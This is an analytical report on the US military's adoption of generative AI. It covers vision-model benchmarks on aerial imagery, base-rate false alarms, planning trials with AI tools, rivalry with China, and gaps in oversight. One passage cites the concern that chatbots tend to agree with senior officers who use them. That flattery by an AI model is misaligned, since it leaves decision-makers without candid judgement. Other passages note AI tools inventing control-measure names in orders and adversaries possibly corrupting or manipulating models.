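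Several newer Gemini models can also process video "agentically". The model looks at parts of the recording, then chooses which other parts to load and in how much detail. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. It could help an analyst find one moment in a long recording. However, a model that loads only what seems relevant may miss unexpected events, and Google recommends the fixed rate for precision across a whole clip. The change log TechDevNotes (2026) recorded documentation of this feature in about September 2026, nearly nine months after Hegseth's video.

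These are the settings of Google's commercial services, and those on GenAI.mil may differ.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Even a model with low error rates can be wrong most of the time when it reports a rare object. Suppose 20 of an analyst's 10,000 images show a missile launcher, and the model detects 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images. It would flag 18 images correctly and about 200 incorrectly.

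| | Launcher in image | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| No alert | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 alerts are correct, or about 8%. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are 499 images without a launcher for every image with one. If half of the images showed launchers, about 98% of the same model's alerts would be correct. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how rare the target is.

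The model would still be useful for sorting. The analyst could look at 218 images instead of 10,000, but would miss two launchers. Treating every alert as a target would be dangerous. For even half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall 11-fold, to about 0.18%.

*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) found a similar problem with two older models, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2. The researchers had each model describe aerial photographs and checked whether the description included the word "car". In one collection, only 13.73% of the photographs in which BLIP-2 reported a car actually contained one. In the other three tests, the share was between 7% and 39%. Current models are far more capable, but when the target is rare, a large share of their detections can still be false.

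### Tests on drone and aerial images

The test closest to what Hegseth described is *Drone-PUR* (2026), which asked 22 general-purpose models 18,431 multiple-choice questions about drone images. About 90% of the objects and areas the researchers marked each took up less than 1% of the image. Gemini-3.5-flash did best, answering 66% of the questions correctly. Models that received the questions without the images scored 30%.

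Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The best score was 94% on one basic perception task but only 39% on counting, where random guessing among the four options would give 25%. On spatial questions, such as which way a vehicle is heading or turning, the best model scored 36%, which was 59 points below people. An analyst might therefore get a correct answer about whether there are trucks in a picture but wrong answers about how many there are and where they are going.

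AI models find cluttered images harder to analyse. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), the best model scored 52% on drone images of crowded scenes but 72% on a collection with more uniform backgrounds. The researchers attributed the difference to busy urban settings and partly hidden objects. Armies deliberately create the same conditions when they park launchers under trees or among civilian lorries.

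*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 67 papers to see what makes aerial images difficult to analyse. In 315 of 318 evaluations, accuracy fell when conditions became harder, for example because the camera flew higher or the objects were smaller. The 318 exclude 15 evaluations from two comparisons that showed the opposite pattern. On one dataset, detectors typically kept only 27% of their low-altitude score at high altitude. Most of the tests used conventional detection and tracking software instead of general models.

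They also found that, on peer-reviewed aerial tests, making a general model ten times larger typically added 3.4 percentage points to its score, while the gap between models and people was at least 19 points. The Pentagon therefore can't count on larger models alone to close that gap, though developers also improve models in other ways.

### Tests on everyday pictures

Models also make mistakes on clear photographs of ordinary objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each.

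Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all errors, and miscounting for 23%. The 73% partly reflects the test itself, since 58% of the questions came with images. An AI model assigned the causes, though a second model that repeated the work found almost the same share.

Extra reasoning helped little with images. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on vision tasks. A model that has misread an image usually reasons from the mistake instead of detecting it.

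The models are improving quickly, which is the best evidence against a pessimistic view. Claude Fable's consistency score on the vision questions rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. The Gemini models available when GenAI.mil opened were older than any of these, so Hegseth's claim was weaker in December 2025 than it would be now.

Other tests from November 2026 gave much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, not including Gemini, on 2,876 visual questions, with three tries at each. The best model solved 65.6% of the questions, and none solved more than 27.5% of those about counting. Much of the difference from *Humanity's First Exam* is due to the questions. Both teams removed questions that models found too easy, so neither set of scores shows how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. But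 both teams found that models were weak at counting.

Locating something precisely is also harder than recognising it. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to mark outlines, hidden surfaces and changes between images by writing a program that drew them. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 points out of 100. Every model scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the picture roughly right than for getting the pixels right. That imprecision can be acceptable in a written summary, but not in aiming a weapon, which requires coordinates. The test did not allow detection software, so a general model with the right tools could do better.

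### Purpose-built detectors

Software built for one kind of image is often faster and more accurate than a general model. A Stanford team, with some funding from US Air Force and Navy research offices, built a system called SIREN that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster. It finds each building and road, classifies the damage, and counts whatever the user asks for. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares SIREN with two leading general models on images from 15 disasters. The task resembles military damage assessment, in which analysts check what a strike destroyed.

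| System | Average error, damaged buildings | Average error, destroyed homes | Time for eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.64 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.49 | 35.8 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 1.81 | 98.0 seconds |
| Always guessing zero | 9.3 | 0.59 | not applicable |

The errors show how many buildings the counts were off by, on average. On destroyed homes, which were rare, GPT-6.1 Sol did three times worse than someone who answered "zero" every time. Missing every destroyed home would only have matched that person's error, so the model must have reported many that weren't there, the same false-alarm problem as in the launcher example.

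Claude did much better. Over all eight questions, its errors were about a third smaller than those from guessing zero. This matched several satellite-image models that the researchers had trained separately for each question, which is impressive for a general model with no special training. But Claude was still far from perfect, as SIREN's errors were about 54% smaller than those from guessing zero.

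The study gives Hegseth's claim about speed some support. Gupta and colleagues estimated that covering 100 square kilometres would take Claude about an hour and a half and GPT about four hours, while services that use people to interpret satellite images take hours or days. But SIREN would take less than two minutes, and the older satellite-image models between 4 and 24 minutes. "Unprecedented" is therefore fair only in comparison with people. The estimates somewhat exaggerate the gap between SIREN and the general models, because the researchers added up the times of eight separate requests, including internet delays, whereas a user could send many requests at once.

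A specialised detector still needs training on the right images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 military videos from France and Norway. The videos showed soldiers, T-72 tanks and other vehicles, sometimes in snow or behind trees. The developers had trained the detectors on civilian pictures.

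The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure of both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. On a stricter version of the measure, none scored above 10% for small objects filmed from the air. The detectors only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle", so they didn't have to tell a tank from a van. Some errors were unimportant, such as a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel. The researchers concluded that training on military images was still "crucial", which supports Hegseth's argument at SpaceX that the Pentagon's own data is valuable.

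These scores can't be used to estimate Maven's accuracy, because the Pentagon has years of drone footage to train its models on. Any accuracy figure for Maven from before 2025 is also a poor guide to the system American forces used in Iran, since the models have changed. Useful new figures would report missed targets and false alarms separately, for each type of target and in both good and bad weather.

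General models can also work together with detectors. *RemoteAgent* (2026) describes a language model that interprets a user's request and passes object detection to dedicated software. On two collections of satellite and aerial images, the combined system came within one percentage point of the best specialised system. Maven already divides the work similarly, and GenAI.mil could do the same if engineers added a detector.

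### Whether general models can identify targets

Andy Markoff, chief executive of the military AI company Smack Technologies, has said that general models cannot identify targets. His company's business depends on customers believing something similar. WIRED's *AI JOE* reported Smack's claim that its models would soon surpass Claude at planning and carrying out military operations. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) reported that one of Smack's products works like well-known generative models but learns from military intelligence and operators' experience. The OECD's *Pentagon Accelerates Military AI Deployment with Smack Technologies Funding* (2026) noted that Smack raised $61 million after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

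Markoff's claim is probably right if it means that a general model working alone isn't reliable enough to identify targets for a strike. That task involves finding a target among thousands of images, distinguishing it from similar civilian vehicles and giving its exact position, and the tests on counting, small objects and precise marking all suggest that such a model would be too unreliable. But the claim is too strong if it means that general models can't recognise military objects at all, because a model that can recognise vehicles in drone images could probably recognise a tank in a clear photograph.

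Reports from the Iran war do not settle this question. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites newspaper reports that American forces used Claude inside Maven to select targets. But Maven's computer-vision models search the imagery, so Claude may have worked from their labels and other intelligence without examining the pictures. A fair test of Markoff's claim would give the same military images to Claude, Gemini and Smack's own model.

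Sherman Williams, an investor in military start-ups, acknowledged to Washington Technology that no start-up would beat the largest general models at reasoning. This matters less for image analysis than for planning, since Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning did little to improve models' vision.

### Why Google Search cannot check an image

In the launch release, CDAO wrote that Gemini for Government was "web-grounded against Google Search" and said this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or made-up answers. Grounding works well for many factual questions, such as the range of a particular missile.

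Google Search is much less useful for a picture that only the user has. Suppose a Marine uploads a photograph from a training exercise and asks what the vehicle in it is. If the model mistakes a missile launcher for a fuel tanker, the search will return accurate information about fuel tankers. The correct facts and links to good sources will then make the mistake harder to notice.

Web search could still help indirectly. The model might find a description of the launcher's wheels or cab to compare with the photograph, and if the image shows a famous building or comes from a news story, a web page may already identify it. But the model can't use search to confirm how many trucks were in a field when a drone flew over it this morning.

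Google's commercial software may not offer grounding for images. Google Cloud's instructions for its developer console say "Grounding isn't supported for multimodal prompts", meaning prompts that combine text with pictures, video or sound. GenAI.mil could have different features, but the release did not explain how a web search would make image analysis more reliable.

That leaves users to check the output, as GenAI.mil reminds them to do. Checking a factual answer against its cited source may take only a minute. Checking an answer about an image means looking at the original or comparing it with another picture of the same place. If the model reports an object in a video, the user can go to that moment and look. But to be sure that the model missed nothing in an hour of footage, someone would have to watch the whole hour.

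## Does rapid adoption give a lasting advantage over rivals?

Rapid adoption probably gives the United States a short-lived advantage. In small trials, military staffs have used AI to write plans and orders faster, and current models handle text better than drone images. But rivals can train their own models on American models' answers, so access to a good chatbot won't set the United States apart for long. A longer lead would have to come from changes in how its forces plan and fight.

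### Whether AI improves staff work

The Air Force measured the largest gains in its DASH experiments, which gave people and AI tools the same combat-planning problems. In DASH 3, in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce outline plans, 48% of which were workable. AI tools from six companies and an Air Force team took less than a minute. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time.

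The comparison favours the software, because the 97% is the result for the best of several tools while the 48% is the result for people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers also chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, for participants who had mostly trained for air operations. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the background data so that its software could use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If the other 12 steps take as long as before, saving 18 minutes on this one makes little difference.

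A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College used general language models, as GenAI.mil does. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way, which took about five hours, or up to 70 hours of labour. Two others built AI agents to do the same job and took two hours, or four hours of labour. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, reported the results in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

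Weist and Kepley rated the pair's briefing 60% equivalent to the large group's, or 90% excluding the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the students' work, so the agents could lose marks for better answers as well as worse ones. The agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students but left out the risk assessments. This was a single trial, and Weist and Kepley do not describe any independent scoring.

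A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried AI under more realistic conditions, during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that the brigade produced three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours. For one order, an officer talked through a defensive plan at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had drafted the order in the Army's format. The officers devised the plan themselves. The captains believe most brigades are much slower, but they had no second brigade for comparison.

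The captains' account shows how faster paperwork could help in combat. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time, leaving the rest for the units below them to prepare. If an operation starts in 69 hours, an order that takes 23 hours leaves the battalions 46, while one that takes 35 leaves 34. Twelve more hours to scout and rehearse would be a real military benefit, though the captains did not measure whether the battalions performed better.

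In May 2025, the Army War College used Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, in a week-long war game. When users asked how long a force would take to move, Donovan gave guesses instead of calculated answers, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025). The contract did not pay for further development, so the fault remained. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have better ways to test them. For example, *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, includes its scenarios and scoring code so that others can repeat it.

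Estimates for the whole military are weaker evidence. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* projects a 17.2% rise in output by applying gains from civilian studies to about 1.9 million military jobs. Physicians in one of those studies took longer per case with GPT-4, and the projection assumes this slowdown would disappear with experience. In June 2026, the Department of War claimed that GenAI.mil's users were cutting many tasks "from months to days", a far larger gain than any of these trials found.

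### Strong and weak users

Average gains can hide large differences between users. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, argued in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that the site would make the military's best people better and its worst people worse. He wrote that ChatGPT can turn nothing into a 70% product within seconds, but going from 95% to 100% takes effort and knowledge of the subject. Weak leaders could use a chatbot to avoid work they should do themselves, such as giving subordinates honest feedback.

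Burke worried most about senior officers, because generals are often surrounded by people who agree with them, and chatbots tend to agree with their users too. He cited Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who had said "Chat and I are really close lately" and talked about using a chatbot for personal decisions. Burke relied on civilian examples and his own experience, and did not directly compare strong and weak users.

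Other evidence suggests that he was right about judgement but less so about drafting. A planner at US Forces Japan wrote in War on the Rocks that AI "raised the floor" of campaign planning by making coherent drafts much easier to produce. That should help weak writers most. But a coherent draft can still be wrong, and inexperienced planners are the least likely to notice. In surveys of military planning teams described in another War on the Rocks article, people used an AI tool less in the later stages of planning, but those who kept using it reported better answers. They may have learned to use it well, or people who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

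Burke's remedy was optional courses, with promotion points for junior troops who finish them. According to the AI chief's testimony to Congress (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*), GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026 and had trained just over 30,000 people. That is about one trained person for every 40 users.

### China's models and its military

Much less is public about how China's military uses generative AI. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* summarises the Pentagon's 2024 report on China, which says the Chinese military expects to field a range of "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030. It is testing autonomous combat drones and AI-supported radar for tracking American aircraft carriers, but these are different from a chatbot for staff officers. The closest public example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported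 in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had built it by adapting Meta's freely available Llama model to answer military questions. The researchers did not say whether the armed forces were using it.

American officials and contractors disagree about whether the United States or China is better at adopting AI. Stanley told Congress that US forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their rivals' only winning strategy was to control the production of AI. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing that AI needs. But Rozanski had told the Reagan forum that adoption was China's particular strength, and Michael had said the Pentagon was behind the American public. Nobody can settle the question from public sources, because they contain no figures for Chinese military use.

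A lead in AI models helps the Pentagon only if it installs new models before rivals catch up. GenAI.mil added its second and third suppliers months late, and the move away from Anthropic, which Vincent reported, rules out one leading company's models for classified work. China's military would also need time to approve and install a model, so the gap between the models the two militaries use could be wider or narrower than the gap between the models their countries' developers have built.

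Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, have a practical advantage because a unit can run them on its own computers. The captains at Fort Polk wanted tools like that because the tools they had needed a connection that an enemy would try to jam.

Rivals can also copy closed models without stealing them, through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems because they can learn from the public models those systems are built on. This is a good reason to doubt that better models will give a lasting lead. But rivals can't use distillation to copy the Pentagon's operational records or the way its staffs work.

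### Why organisation matters more than the model

Armies have often owned a new weapon for years before working out how to use it. Wilcox and Pfaff point out that early tanks moved at walking pace because commanders assigned them to the infantry, and that sceptical commanders limited aircraft to reconnaissance. Enthusiasts expected too much of aircraft, such as the Italian air marshal Giulio Douhet, who argued that bombers could force an enemy to surrender without costly ground battles. Tanks and aircraft reached their potential only after armies developed the doctrine (agreed methods of fighting) and supply systems to support them. Wilcox and Pfaff expect the same of generative AI, and warn that using it only to speed up old procedures would waste it.

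The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued more generally in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Rivals can quickly copy something cheap that fits their existing organisation. By that test, a chatbot for office staff offers a short lead, because it costs little per person and people can use it without changing their jobs. A headquarters rebuilt around AI would be much harder to copy.

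This second kind of change happens slowly. The XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a far larger targeting team with about 20 people, but Wilcox and Pfaff wrote in December 2025 that the Army had not yet changed its doctrine, or the targeting staffs in its other corps, to reflect that result.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, accepts much of this argument. He told Congress, "The world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow." He said Project Maven succeeded because its engineers worked beside analysts, studied how they made decisions and built tools to suit them. The GenAI.mil Task Force, which Collins described, is trying something similar with Army units.

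This partly supports the launch release. The CDAO forecast that an "AI-driven culture change" would dominate the "digital battlefield", and historians of tanks and aircraft would agree that new habits matter more than new equipment. But the CDAO expected the software to change the culture, whereas armies had to work out new doctrine through years of experiment. Frequent use is also not enough, because officers could consult Gemini every morning and still write the same documents for the same meetings.

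Whether AI changes the outcome of a war is harder to judge. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Iran campaign had put AI "at the heart of American warfighting", referring to Claude inside Maven, not to GenAI.mil. Iran is also much weaker than China, so the campaign offers little evidence about a war in which both sides have good models and can attack each other's networks.

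Even Iran found a weak point in commercial data centres. Stanley testified that its drones and missiles had targeted centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He proposes building small, movable computing centres that work without a connection. But Harper reported that Stanley said "We don't have the capacity" in September, as the Pentagon is already short of computing power.

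### Errors, lost skills and spies

Unchecked errors could cancel the time that AI saves. The captains at Fort Polk found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the map lines that coordinate an advance) and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The AI also invented names for control measures that were not in the original order. Experienced section chiefs caught these mistakes, any of which could have led American units to miss a meeting point or fire on each other.

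Officials say people will check the output. After the earlier DASH 2 experiment, Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) and other reporters that there was "still going to have to be a human in the loop". But the volume of output makes checking difficult. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Someone who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. Commanders would look only at the highest-ranked options, so they would have to trust the software's ranking. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but he said the team remained alert to the risk.

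The Pentagon has also left much of its oversight work undone. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that by April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan. Officials told the auditors that the division had not organised meetings of its working council because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate new systems thoroughly.

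Loss of skill would take longer to appear. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that junior officers may get worse at analysis if they hand it to a model, but argue that AI can sharpen their skills by freeing them for harder problems. Stanley similarly told Congress that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". Nobody has tested either claim over the years it takes a young officer to reach a senior staff post. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Officers who have worked through a plan themselves are better able to change it when it fails. The captains give the most practical advice, which is that staffs should rehearse planning without their AI tools.

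GenAI.mil also gives foreign spies a single, valuable target. Unclassified records such as travel bookings, spare-parts orders and training schedules may together reveal which unit is about to deploy. Annett and Giordano warn that adversaries could steal or corrupt data and manipulate models. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues more broadly that the adoption of corporate AI is eroding discipline.

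The Pentagon accredited the site's models for its more sensitive unclassified data, and OpenAI says that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train its public models. This addresses the fear that companies will reuse the data, but not that a spy will get into that environment. Michael has put some of the burden on suppliers, saying that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Probasco's point about home computers is a better defence of the site, since one well-guarded target may be safer than thousands of unguarded ones.

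### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asked Washington to help develop a plan for slowing the whole AI race (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The Pentagon refused to slow its own work, arguing that doing so would let adversaries gain ground (Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, 2026). Graham reported in September that Stanley similarly said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

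A slowdown in developing new models would leave GenAI.mil and Maven running, so it would not be disarmament, which means giving up weapons one already has. If the lasting advantage comes from reorganising staffs and writing doctrine, the Pentagon could keep doing both with the models it has. The best argument for his position is that Chinese developers could catch up if only American developers stopped, but his objection does not apply to a slowdown that China joined.

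Talk of a race describes only part of American policy. Hegseth's January strategy assumed an "AI arms race", as Singh (2026) pointed out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) read two directives Trump issued in June as a more cautious approach, although both also claimed to seek faster adoption. In August, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) still saw the United States and China moving apart on how to govern AI, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

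Rivals can compete and still agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The United States and China have done so once with AI. When President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, both governments affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover planning tools or chatbots. "Arms race" therefore only partly describes relations between the two countries, though it still fits the Pentagon's orders to adopt AI quickly.
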